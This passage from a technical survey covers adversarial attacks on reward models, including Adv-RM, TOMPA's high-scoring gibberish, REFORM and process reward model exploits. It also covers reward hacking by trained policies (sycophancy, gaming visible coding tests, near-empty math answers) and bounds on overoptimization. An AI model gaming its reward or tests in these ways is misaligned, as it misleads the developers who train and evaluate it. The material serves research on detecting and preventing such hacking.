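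The retrained models also improved later policy training. In the setting with a known gold reward, policies trained with them reached a slightly higher peak gold reward and then lost little of it, whereas policies trained with ordinary reward models clearly hacked the reward. With human preference data, policies kept improving on the original model for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. The augmentation from *RRM*, which adds responses to other prompts, was a strong competitor but made training less stable. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3 to 84.0 percent.

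This is more direct evidence than a lower attack success rate, because it tracks quality during training. The small gain at the peak also limits Adv-RM's practical value, since a developer who can tell when quality starts to fall could stop there and keep most of the benefit without the extra computation. Two rounds of Adv-RM raised the total from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. But a later and gentler decline is still useful, because developers struggle to measure quality during training.

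Nemotron 70B was the gold reward in this experiment, but Adv-RM fooled it in 83 percent of human-judged cases when it was the target, so its scores on unusual text are an imperfect check. The results with human preference data also rely on DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B, which makes it less likely that the improvement reflects one judge's errors.

### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Adv-RM needs a second reward model because its attacker writes text that might be good and deserve a high score. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by scrambling the attacker's text before the reward model reads it. Any high score is then plainly an error, and the attack needs only the target reward model's scores.

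The TOMPA method places a fixed token mapping between the attacker and the reward model. A language model represents each token by a number. In one version, the attacker is a Qwen model, the reward model is a Llama model, and the reward model's tokenizer decodes the attacker's numbers. The two models number their tokens differently, so a fluent sentence becomes a jumble. In the other version, both models use the same numbering, but a fixed random permutation swaps almost every token for another. The reward model scores the jumble, and GRPO updates the attacker on its original tokens.

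The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. Zhang and colleagues trained the attacker on 10,000 prompts from real conversations and tested it on 100 others, generating eight responses to each. An attack succeeds if it scores higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Responses | Mean score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reference answers | 17.48 | – |
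| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Attacker's tokens decoded by the other tokenizer | 33.64 | 97.6% |
| Attacker's tokens after random permutation | 43.78 | 100% |

The high-scoring responses are strings of code terms, punctuation and fragments from several languages. If the scores are read as Bradley–Terry scores, a lead of 26.3 points over GPT-5 means odds of more than 250 billion to one that a person would prefer the gibberish. The best of the eight permuted responses to each prompt averaged 44.54, so the reward model's highest possible score is at least that.

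Random tokens score far below good answers, so the model does not score all gibberish highly. The permuted text scored even lower before the attacker had learned anything, averaging −18.15 and beating GPT-5 only 1.1 percent of the time. The high scores come from rare patterns that the search had to find, so a developer who checked the model on random text would have concluded that it handles nonsense correctly.

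The same approach worked on a Qwen version of the reward model. Mean scores reached 16.86 and 14.81 with the two mappings, compared with 8.12 for GPT-5 and −7.94 for random tokens. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate attacker in each case and did not test whether attacks on one model transfer to the other.

The patterns are sensitive to length. Responses from the two-tokenizer attack scored above 30 on average at the full 2,048 tokens, the maximum in training, but only about 7 when Zhang and colleagues cut them to 1,792 tokens. The attacker had therefore learned text that scores highly as a whole, though most of its parts would earn little on their own.

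Ordinary policy training is unlikely to find these responses, because a policy that starts with fluent language almost never writes gibberish. TOMPA's token mapping turns the policy's fluent text into gibberish from the first step, and TOMPA also omits the KL penalty. The attack therefore shows how badly the scoring function can fail, but it doesn't measure the risk in a typical training run.

### Failures found without training an attacker

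These attacks take a lot of compute because they use reinforcement learning. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) proposes REFORM, which instead uses the reward model's scores to guide an existing language model. At each step, REFORM takes the language model's five most likely next tokens and favours the one that moves the score in the wrong direction while keeping the text likely.

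The method searches for bad responses with high scores by taking a language model trained on reversed preferences, which tends to write bad responses, and steering it towards higher scores. It searches for good responses with low scores by steering a normally trained model towards lower scores. The guidance is approximate because the reward model has to score unfinished responses during the search but was trained only on complete ones.

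REFORM was clearly better than random changes or prompted rewriting at finding good responses with low scores, but not at finding bad responses with high scores, which are the errors that policy training exploits. Allowing ten or more candidate tokens exposed more of these errors but made the text less readable, so Pathmanathan and Huang kept the limit at five.

For retraining, they took the 5 percent of training pairs with the lowest loss, which earlier work had found to be especially influential. They generated variants of both responses in each pair and kept those that reversed the model's ranking. A new reward model trained on the old and new pairs was less sensitive, on average, to added length, repetition, capital letters and misspellings, though its results for capital letters were slightly worse. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3 to 62.7 percent on one dataset and from 68.8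 to 67.0 percent on the other.

Updating the existing model on the failures alone reduced its accuracy on the second dataset to 51.5 percent, barely better than guessing. Such training can correct the failures but make the model much worse on other data, which is a good reason to mix the failures with the original data.

Policies trained with the new reward model produced responses that were as readable as before and somewhat less harmful according to Gemini, Google's language model. Pathmanathan and Huang tested robustness with four changes they had chosen in advance, but they did not repeat their search on the retrained model, so they cannot tell how many failures of the original kind remain. They do not claim general robustness.

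### Process reward models under increasing pressure

These attacks are hard to compare because they use different targets. Tiwari and colleagues applied several levels of pressure to one kind of target, process reward models for mathematics. They first made fixed changes, then optimised tokens, and finally trained policies.

For the fixed changes, GPT-4o rewrote existing solutions or altered the questions. The table shows the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

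| Change | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Longer wording | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Shorter wording | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| No question at all | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both models correctly ignored changes of style, but they responded much less consistently to faulty logic. A false assumption lowered Skywork 7B's score by only 0.15 on average, and a missing question barely changed Qwen 7B's score. According to the study's text, Skywork penalised unrelated questions heavily and Qwen mostly ignored them, but the averages show a larger drop for Qwen. It is therefore unclear which model handles that case better.

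Tiwari and colleagues also tested whether the optimised tokens worked on new problems. The tokens had greatly raised the scores of flawed solutions only on the smallest model, Skywork 1.5B. They optimised 100 tokens on eight flawed solutions from a 2024 mathematics contest and added the same tokens to eight solutions from the 2025 contest. The average score from Skywork 1.5B rose from 0.305 to 0.924. The tokens were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore", and one string was enough for all eight problems.

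Skywork 7B's average on the new problems rose by at most 0.07, and Qwen 7B's fell from 0.287 to 0.245. Tiwari and colleagues attribute Qwen's resistance to its use of the lowest step score. But on the 2024 problems, inserting a single optimised token cut Qwen's average from 0.658 to 0.355. The unchanged solutions scored higher, so the result may reflect a poor search more than a robust model. Each set had only eight solutions, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

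Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the 2024 contest problems. With Skywork 1.5B as the reward, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 3 to 4 percent. With Qwen 7B, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy's near-empty answers were all a single sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. A policy this small solves few contest problems anyway, so the rising score is stronger evidence of hacking than the low accuracy.

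To find out what Skywork 1.5B was rewarding, they rephrased the trained policy's solutions to the 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the policy's average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. Style therefore accounts for 0.169 of the 0.395-point gain, or 43 percent. Better mathematics can't explain much of the other 57 percent, because accuracy on the training problems had barely changed.

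Rephrasing ordinary solutions had lowered Skywork 7B's scores by only 0.02 on average. The two tests used models of different sizes, so they are only loosely comparable, but the results suggest that a sensitivity too small to notice in a fixed test can become a large error once a policy has been trained long enough to exploit it.

Such training can fail because a gap opens between reward and quality, or because the responses being compared all get the same reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares a proxy reward with an exact true reward in 15 training runs. In the runs it classes as hacked, the gap between the two widened from the first steps. In another run, which rewarded only the outcome, the proxy reward stayed at its maximum. Nearly every group of responses had identical scores, so their advantages were zero and the policy had almost nothing to learn from.

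### When the attacker adapts

After two rounds of retraining, Adv-RM could no longer find bad responses that its targets scored highly. Its search was guided by disagreement between two particular models, so a different search may still find failures. Similarly, training against editing attacks gave little protection against swaps that the training did not include.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with Adv-RM. The method trains a "hacker" to get high scores from a fixed reward model, and an "auditor", a small classifier, to recognise the hacker's responses from the reward model's hidden state. The hacker also earns reward for escaping detection, so each has to keep adapting to the other. Later policy training uses the auditor's estimate that a response is genuine to scale down the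 reward for responses that look like exploits.

The table shows their results for policies based on Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees. Gaming means exploiting visible tests instead of solving a coding task.

| Condition | Sycophancy | Response length in tokens | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before policy training | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
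| Ordinary reward model with KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% |
| Reward model retrained with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Reward scaled by the auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Adv-RM helped on all three measures in this independent test, but a good deal of hacking remained. Beigi and colleagues explain that sycophancy and gaming come from biases in the training data that both of Adv-RM's reward models share, so the two models' scores do not differ on them. Retraining on the hacker's responses did better, which fits this explanation because the hacker does not rely on differences between the two models' scores.

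Beigi and colleagues describe a retrained reward model as a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, and the auditor as continuous protection. However, they freeze the auditor before policy training starts. The policy then maximises a reward that includes the auditor's verdict, so training can also reward it for exploiting the auditor's errors. Having trained the auditor against the hacker may make those errors harder to find, but a longer or stronger policy training run could still uncover them. They do not report training a new hacker against the finished system.

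Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, repeated the attack after each repair. Their reward was a rubric, a weighted list of criteria that a language model checks, rather than a scalar reward model. An adversary was given the rubric and wrote an answer that met as many criteria as possible while being as useless as possible. The same model wrote an honest answer without the rubric. If the honest answer did not outscore the adversarial one by at least 0.20, a repair step added criteria that favoured the honest answer, and the adversary tried again.

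After the first repair, the adversary found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases, or 84 percent. Under the required lead, an exploit counts even if it scores slightly below the honest answer, so this figure looks worse than it is. In the repairs that Dai and colleagues accepted, the exploit's average lead over the honest answer fell from 0.43 to 0.01. On average, the useless answer now scored about the same as the honest one instead of clearly higher. This is progress, but the reward is still far from reliable.

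Even these incomplete repairs improved training. On a benchmark of clinical tasks, a 9-billion-parameter policy scored 0.533 when trained with the adversary and 0.506 when trained without it in an otherwise identical system. A repair can therefore be worthwhile even if the next attack usually succeeds, provided that the remaining exploits yield less reward or are harder for the policy to find.

Another approach is to keep attacking the reward model throughout its training. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) alternate between training a generator of faulty reasoning steps and training a process reward model, with five updates to each at a time. Half of the reward model's examples are correct steps, and the other half come from current and past versions of the generator, so that the reward model learns to detect new errors without forgetting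 old ones. When the reward model guided other language models through mathematics problems, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average than with the strongest competing reward model.

This method requires a way to identify which generated steps are wrong. Juneja and colleagues check each step's numbers, named entities and order of operations against a reference solution. Open-ended tasks, where developers depend most on learned scores, have no such reference. The experiments also used the reward model only to choose among candidate steps, which optimises against it less strongly than training a policy would. Juneja and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the contest reaches an equilibrium, but they do not claim that their neural networks reach it.

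Repeatedly updating a scalar reward model also has mixed results. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated updates can reduce overoptimization, but only with particular choices about how to update the model and which data to carry over.

A stronger test of retraining would be to train a new attacker against the final reward model, using a different search signal, and report how much search the attacker needs to succeed. TOMPA would suit this test because it needs no second model and does not rely on disagreement. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding its gibberish to the training data but did not try this. Even if that stopped gibberish from scoring highly, it might not do the same for readable bad responses, which a normal policy is far more likely to write.

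## How optimisation turns scoring errors into reward hacking

A search can find bad responses that a reward model scores far above good ones. Whether those responses damage a policy depends on how likely the policy was to write them before training and how far training moves it.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) distinguishes the errors a policy could exploit from those a particular optimiser will find. Suppose any policy at distance d from the starting policy has an average error of at most ε(d), where ε never decreases as d grows. Keeping the policy within distance D then limits its average error to ε(D). A larger D raises that limit, but the policies that training reaches may still avoid the regions where the errors lie.

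A scoring error can also do harm without giving a bad response the highest score. If a bad response outscores the best one, maximising the proxy can lead to reward hacking. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes a milder case, in which the bad response scores above the policy's current average but below the best response. Training can then stall near the bad response, which delays improvement without reversing it.

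### The overoptimization curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quality changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked its proxy and gold scores.

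The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. With d = √KL, these formulas fitted the change in gold reward R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-n, α is the initial slope and β determines how soon the curve turns down. The peak is at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold reward would peak at 1.25 at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats and return to its starting level at 25 nats.

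Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. It then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold reward fell more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less gold reward than the smaller one because it started from a higher level, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

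In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty worked like early stopping, because the gold reward depended only on the KL divergence reached, with or without a penalty. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Reinforcement learning also reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar change in scores, so the same KL divergence does not represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

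The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO, IPO and SLiC, which train a policy directly on preference pairs. The experiments used summarisation models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and GPT-4 as the judge. Win rates rose and then fell as the allowed KL divergence grew. With loose limits, most models performed best after a quarter of a pass through the data. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d did about equally well, so the general shape is better established than the exact formula.

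A gold reward model is also only a stand-in for people. Gao and colleagues point out that reward models may share errors, and that their experimental design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

### Why random noise is not enough

Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The highest-scoring of 64 responses then scores about 3.3 points above average, and half of that gain is quality. The score overstates the improvement, but higher-scoring responses are still better on average.

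Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Such noise never lowers the gold reward, so they attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the link between score and quality weakens as responses become less like the training data. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary responses that longer answers are better, then keep rewarding length after it stops improving the answers.

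### How much the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues supplied one in September 2026. In their mathematical model, every possible response has a gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of responses are relevant to any given prompt. A policy that uses M comparisons and stays within a KL divergence of K can improve the gold reward by at most

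σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The second term exists because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about the rest. Once the KL budget K exceeds roughly log(pM), increasing it further cannot raise this limit. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, this threshold is about 6.4 nats.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and, for each proxy, recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n selection reached with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0 percent, so the evidence is much stronger for slow growth than for √log M specifically. Tests on the two larger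 proxies favoured √log M over log M when the labels contained no noise.

This means a KL budget should depend on how much data trained the reward model. It also implies sharply diminishing returns from adding data, since a 500-fold increase, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises √log M by only 40 percent.

The theorem limits the peak but doesn't explain the fall after it. To show that a policy can come close to the limit, the proof uses an ideal proxy, equal to the expected gold reward given the data. Optimising this proxy harder never lowers the average gold reward, so the decline must come from differences between a trained reward model and the ideal one. The experiments select or reweight responses from a fixed model rather than training a policy, and they use no human labels.

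### A bound on the average error

A related argument gives an upper limit on the scoring error a policy can accumulate. For one prompt, let the error ε be the score minus the true quality, shifted by a constant so that its average under the starting policy π₀ is zero. This shift does not change the policy.

The error is sub-Gaussian with scale s if, for every number t,

average of exp(tε) under π₀ ≤ exp(t²s²/2)

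A normal distribution with standard deviation s satisfies this exactly. The tails of other sub-Gaussian errors fall off at least as fast, up to constants.

The derivation starts from an inequality that holds for any function f and any policy π at KL divergence K from π₀:

average of f under π ≤ K + log(average of exp(f) under π₀)

The right side minus the left side is itself a KL divergence, from π to the policy that multiplies each probability under π₀ by exp(f) and rescales. KL divergence is never negative, so the inequality holds. Setting f = tε, with t positive, and dividing by t gives

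average error under π ≤ K/t + ts²/2

The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/s, where both terms equal s√(K/2). Therefore

average error under π ≤ s√(2K)

Mroueh (2024) proves this bound for the reward in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, and Aouad and colleagues use the same argument for the gold reward. The argument also holds for the error.

For best-of-n selection, K is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) contains an earlier proof, which Mroueh extends to more realistic rewards. With n = 64, K is at most 4.16 − 0.98 ≈ 3.17 nats, so the average error is at most s√6.35, or about 2.5s. The error would nearly reach this bound if all differences in score came from normally distributed errors, because the winning response would then have an average error of about 2.3s.

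Subtracting the bound from the gain in score gives a guaranteed minimum gain in quality. In the earlier example with equal amounts of quality and noise, s is 1 and best-of-64 raises the score by 3.3 points. At most 2.5 of those points can be error, so quality must rise by at least 0.8. The actual rise is about 1.7. But calculating this minimum requires s, which nobody can measure without a better source of quality judgements than the reward model.

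Developers who set a penalty coefficient don't know K in advance. They find out how far the policy has moved only as it trains. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that the effect of proxy errors on the optimal policy grows exponentially as the penalty gets weaker.

The bound is also hard to reconcile with the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted. They found that the proxy reward grew roughly in proportion to d while the gold reward curved downwards, so the gap between them grew faster than d. For a fixed s, the bound grows only in proportion to d. If the errors are sub-Gaussian, the fitted curves must therefore stop holding at some large enough d, although that may be well beyond the range of the experiments.

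### How heavy tails defeat the bound

Mroueh shows that the bound gains an extra term proportional to K when the tails of the errors shrink only exponentially. If the tails are even heavier, no bound based on KL divergence exists.

Suppose an error above one million has probability 10⁻¹² under the starting policy. A new policy raises this probability to 10⁻³ and scales down all other responses equally. Its KL divergence is

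0.001 · log(10⁻³ / 10⁻¹²) + 0.999 · log(0.999) ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02 nats

The average error rises by at least 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000. At the same KL divergence, the average of a sub-Gaussian error with s = 1 could rise by only 0.2. The new policy behaves just like the old one 999 times in 1,000, so its KL divergence is very small, but its average score rises far more than its quality does.

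*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) generalises this example to any heavy-tailed reward, proving that a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than exp(−tx) for every positive t.

The proof raises the probability of rewards above a threshold t to c/t, which adds about c to the average. The KL cost is at most about

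(c/t) · log(1 / P(reward > t))

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the required divergence from the starting policy shrinks towards zero as t rises. If quality itself is light-tailed, a policy this close to the starting one can be at most slightly better. Kwa and colleagues call this result catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such policies exist but do not show that training will find them, and they note that a bounded reward function rules them out.

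By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty lets the optimal policy reach any level of quality.

### What the measured tails looked like

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one with 1.4 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short responses from a Llama chat model. The scores for the Llama responses looked roughly normally distributed, as did the smaller model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Overall, the reward models appeared light-tailed.

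These are tails of the score, but the theorem for light tails concerns the error. A light-tailed score makes a light-tailed error likely but doesn't prove it, because heavy tails in the error and in quality could cancel. The theorem also assumes that error is independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues doubt. They suggest that dependence between the two explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall even though reward models seem to have light tails.

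One of their examples shows how dependence between error and quality can limit the average quality of high-scoring responses. Quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. When quality is between −1 and 1, the score includes a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4. Otherwise the score is exact. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but very high scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors, because exact scores that high are far rarer. As the required score rises without limit, the average quality of the responses that reach it approaches 1 instead of growing with the score.

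### Light tails and extreme inputs together

The high-scoring gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found with TOMPA is consistent with the light tails that Kwa and colleagues measured on other reward models. A tail describes how often extreme scores occur under a particular policy, and a fluent policy almost never writes such gibberish.

Kwa and colleagues put a number on the cost of reaching unlikely text. They used a gradient-guided search to find a token string that Starling scored at 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses. The natural logarithm of the string's probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. A policy that wrote this string 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of about

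0.01 · (log 0.01 + 1,340) ≈ 13.4 nats

Its average score would rise by only about 0.02. With the same 13.4 nats, best-of-n selection could choose the best of more than a million ordinary responses.

The calculation covers one exact string, but a policy can also learn a pattern that many responses share, in which case their combined probability is what matters. If one response in 1,000 contains some overrated feature, a policy can always produce that feature at a KL divergence of only log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. A modest error on a fairly common kind of response can therefore be more dangerous in training than an enormous error on gibberish. The near-empty answers that Tiwari and colleagues' policy learned to write are probably closer to the first case.

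Ordinary sampling can miss dangerous errors too. An error of 40 points with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would have about an 85 percent chance of never appearing in 16,000 samples. Raising its probability to 10 percent would require a KL divergence of 0.83 nats and add 4 points to the average error. An estimate of s = 1 from the samples would have given a limit of 1.3 points. The measurements support light tails only down to probabilities of roughly 1 in 10,000, but the bound also depends on rarer errors.

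### Replacing KL with Rényi divergence

KL divergence puts a low price on rare but drastic changes because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose limiting the Rényi divergence instead. For an order α greater than 1 (unrelated to the α in the fitted curves), it is

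D_α = 1/(α − 1) · log(average of (π/π₀)^α under π₀)

As α approaches 1, this divergence becomes the KL divergence. Higher values of α penalise large ratios more heavily. In the example with the one-million error, the new policy multiplies a probability of 10⁻¹² by 10⁹. With α = 2, the average of the squared ratio is about 10⁻¹² × 10¹⁸ = 10⁶. The divergence is therefore log 10⁶, or 13.8 nats, while the KL divergence is only 0.02. Holding D₂ to 0.02 would keep the probability of the error below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ and its contribution to the average score at about 0.14 instead of 1,000.

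The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a general version of this limit. If the error has mean zero and standard deviation S under the starting policy, then

average error under π ≤ S√(exp(D₂) − 1)

This bound requires only a finite variance. For best-of-64, D₂ is at most 3.47, so the average error is at most 5.6S, roughly twice the sub-Gaussian figure. The difference grows with n because this bound increases like √n and the sub-Gaussian bound only like √log n. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) shows that when only the reward model's average squared error is known, the gap between best-of-n and the best achievable quality can likewise grow in proportion to √n.

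Best-of-n still avoids the catastrophic case, because it multiplies the probability of any response by at most n. Under best-of-64, the probability of the response with an error of one million would rise from 10⁻¹² to at most 6.4 × 10⁻¹¹.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a family of heavy-tailed rewards, fixing the Rényi divergence at any order above 1 limits how far the average reward can rise. Their bound contains a constant that remains even when the divergence is zero, so it is of little use for small changes.

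A Rényi limit also changes how strongly the best policy favours high scores. Under a KL limit, the best policy multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/λ), where r is the response's score and λ is a constant that depends on the limit. Under a Rényi limit with α = 2, the multiplier is proportional to the amount by which r exceeds a threshold, and responses below the threshold get probability zero. A response 10 points above the threshold therefore gets ten times the multiplier of one that is 1 point above. Under KL with λ = 1, the ratio would be about 8,100.

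In their first experiment, Zhang and colleagues deliberately made a reward heavy-tailed by raising the size of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign, which preserves the ranking of the responses. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO and scored its responses with a stronger reward model. These scores rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but generally rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10.

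A further experiment repeated a version of the TOMPA attack with a penalty added. With a KL penalty, the target reward model's score kept climbing while a second reward model's score rose and fell. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, the two scores tended to rise together and then flatten. The second model's score is weak evidence of quality because that model was given scrambled text without the prompt.

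The comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the penalty's type from that of its strength. All the runs used the same penalty coefficient, but Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL divergence, so the Rényi runs faced a stronger penalty for the same change of policy. Some of their stability may come from less optimisation. A fairer test would tune each penalty separately and compare the highest quality each reaches. The first experiment also used artificial tails, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that ordinary reward models have them.

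### What a uniform error bound would guarantee

All these limits depend on how errors are distributed under the starting policy. A uniform bound avoids this by requiring that the score differ from true quality by at most e for every possible response. Let r(π) and q(π) be a policy's average score and average quality. If π̂ has the highest average score among the available policies and π* has the highest average quality, then

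q(π̂) ≥ r(π̂) − e ≥ r(π*) − e ≥ q(π*) − 2e

The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle step holds because no available policy scores higher than π̂. Optimising the proxy therefore loses at most 2e of true reward, however far the policy moves and whatever the tails look like. The loss can reach 2e. With e = 0.5, responses of quality 3.0 and 2.0 might both score 2.5, and choosing the second loses one point.

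Errors that are the same for every response to a prompt don't count towards e. For best-of-n, Mroueh obtains a slightly smaller error term, which depends on how much selection changes the distribution of responses. This term is at most 0.5e for n = 2 and 1.84e for n = 64.

Current reward models are far from having a useful uniform error bound. TOMPA's gibberish outscored GPT-5's answers by 26 points on average. If the gibberish is no better than those answers, e must be at least 13 for that reward model, and the guarantee would permit a loss of 26 points. When the score and true quality are both bounded, some finite e always exists, but it may be as large as the whole scale. Methods that discount uncertain scores try to lower the scores most likely to be too high, without needing one e for all responses.

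Local stability does not provide a uniform bound either. For example, a reward model might add 0.01 points for every extra word. A one-word edit would then change the score by at most 0.01 through length, but 1,000 words of padding would raise it by 10 points.

Stability limits how much the score changes between neighbouring responses, whereas e limits the distance between the score and the truth. To get from one to the other, suppose the error is at most e₀ on a response whose quality people have checked. If the score changes by at most K_r per unit of distance and true quality by at most K_q, then the error at distance D is at most

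e₀ + (K_r + K_q)D

This gives a useful uniform bound only if every response the policy might write is close to one that people have checked. It also requires a limit on how fast true quality can change as the response changes, but inserting a single "not" can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

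## Certificates for regressors from random smoothing

Randomized smoothing can prove local stability for networks that are too large for the verifiers described earlier. It replaces the model with a smoothed one, whose output at an input x is a summary of the original model's outputs on many noisy copies of x. The noise limits how fast this summary can change, so the proof needs only the original model's outputs and works for a network of any size or design.

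The guarantee covers only the smoothed model. Smoothing does not make the original model more robust, so developers who want the guarantee have to use the smoothed output.

### From noisy copies to a guarantee

Random smoothing makes n copies of the input and adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy. It runs the model on each noisy copy and summarises the n outputs, for example by their mean or median. It then bounds how far this summary could move if an attacker shifted the input by any δ of Euclidean length at most R. The certified radius is the largest R for which this bound stays within a chosen tolerance.

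Such a bound exists because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlap. If the copies of x produce some outcome with probability p, the copies of x + δ produce it with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ)

and at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + R/σ). Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With p = 0.9 and R = σ/2, the lower limit is Φ(1.28 − 0.5), or about 0.78.

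Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that no better guarantee is possible for classifiers if p is the only thing known about the model. In the worst case, a flat boundary perpendicular to δ separates the inputs that produce the outcome from those that don't. Then only the noise along δ matters, and it is a single normal variable whatever the dimension of the input.

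The smoothed classifier returns the most common category among the noisy copies. If that category has probability p above one half, the prediction cannot change within a radius of σΦ⁻¹(p). On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier was right on 67 percent of clean images and certifiably right on 49 percent at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 0.5, it was right on 57 percent and certifiably right on 19 percent at a radius of 2.

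The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. For a 224 × 224 colour image, a noise vector with σ = 0.25 has a length of about 97, compared with a certified radius of 0.5. A network trained only on clean images may fail on nearly every noisy copy, so Cohen and colleagues trained the underlying network on noisy images.

### Averaging the outputs

A regressor has no categories to count, so the obvious summary is the mean. Suppose the outputs always lie between l and u. Let g(x) be the mean over noisy copies of x, and let m = (g(x) − l)/(u − l) be its position within that interval. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, give the bound

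g(x + δ) ≤ l + (u − l) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) + R/σ)

with a matching lower bound that has a minus sign before R/σ.

The bound is weak when the interval is wide. The reward model in the earlier example had a ceiling 128 points above its bias and a floor 128 points below. If the bias and the mean are both 0, a shift of R = σ/2 could raise the mean to −128 + 256 × 0.69, or about 49 points. The limit would still be 49 if every noisy output lay between −0.1 and 0.1, because the formula ignores how the outputs are spread. The bound must also hold for a model that returns −128 on half the copies and 128 on the other half, where a small shift can turn many low outputs into high ones.

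A mean close to either end of the interval has a tighter bound. The same shift could raise a mean 95 percent of the way up the interval by only 8.7 points. When the outputs have no known limits, the formula gives no bound.

### The median

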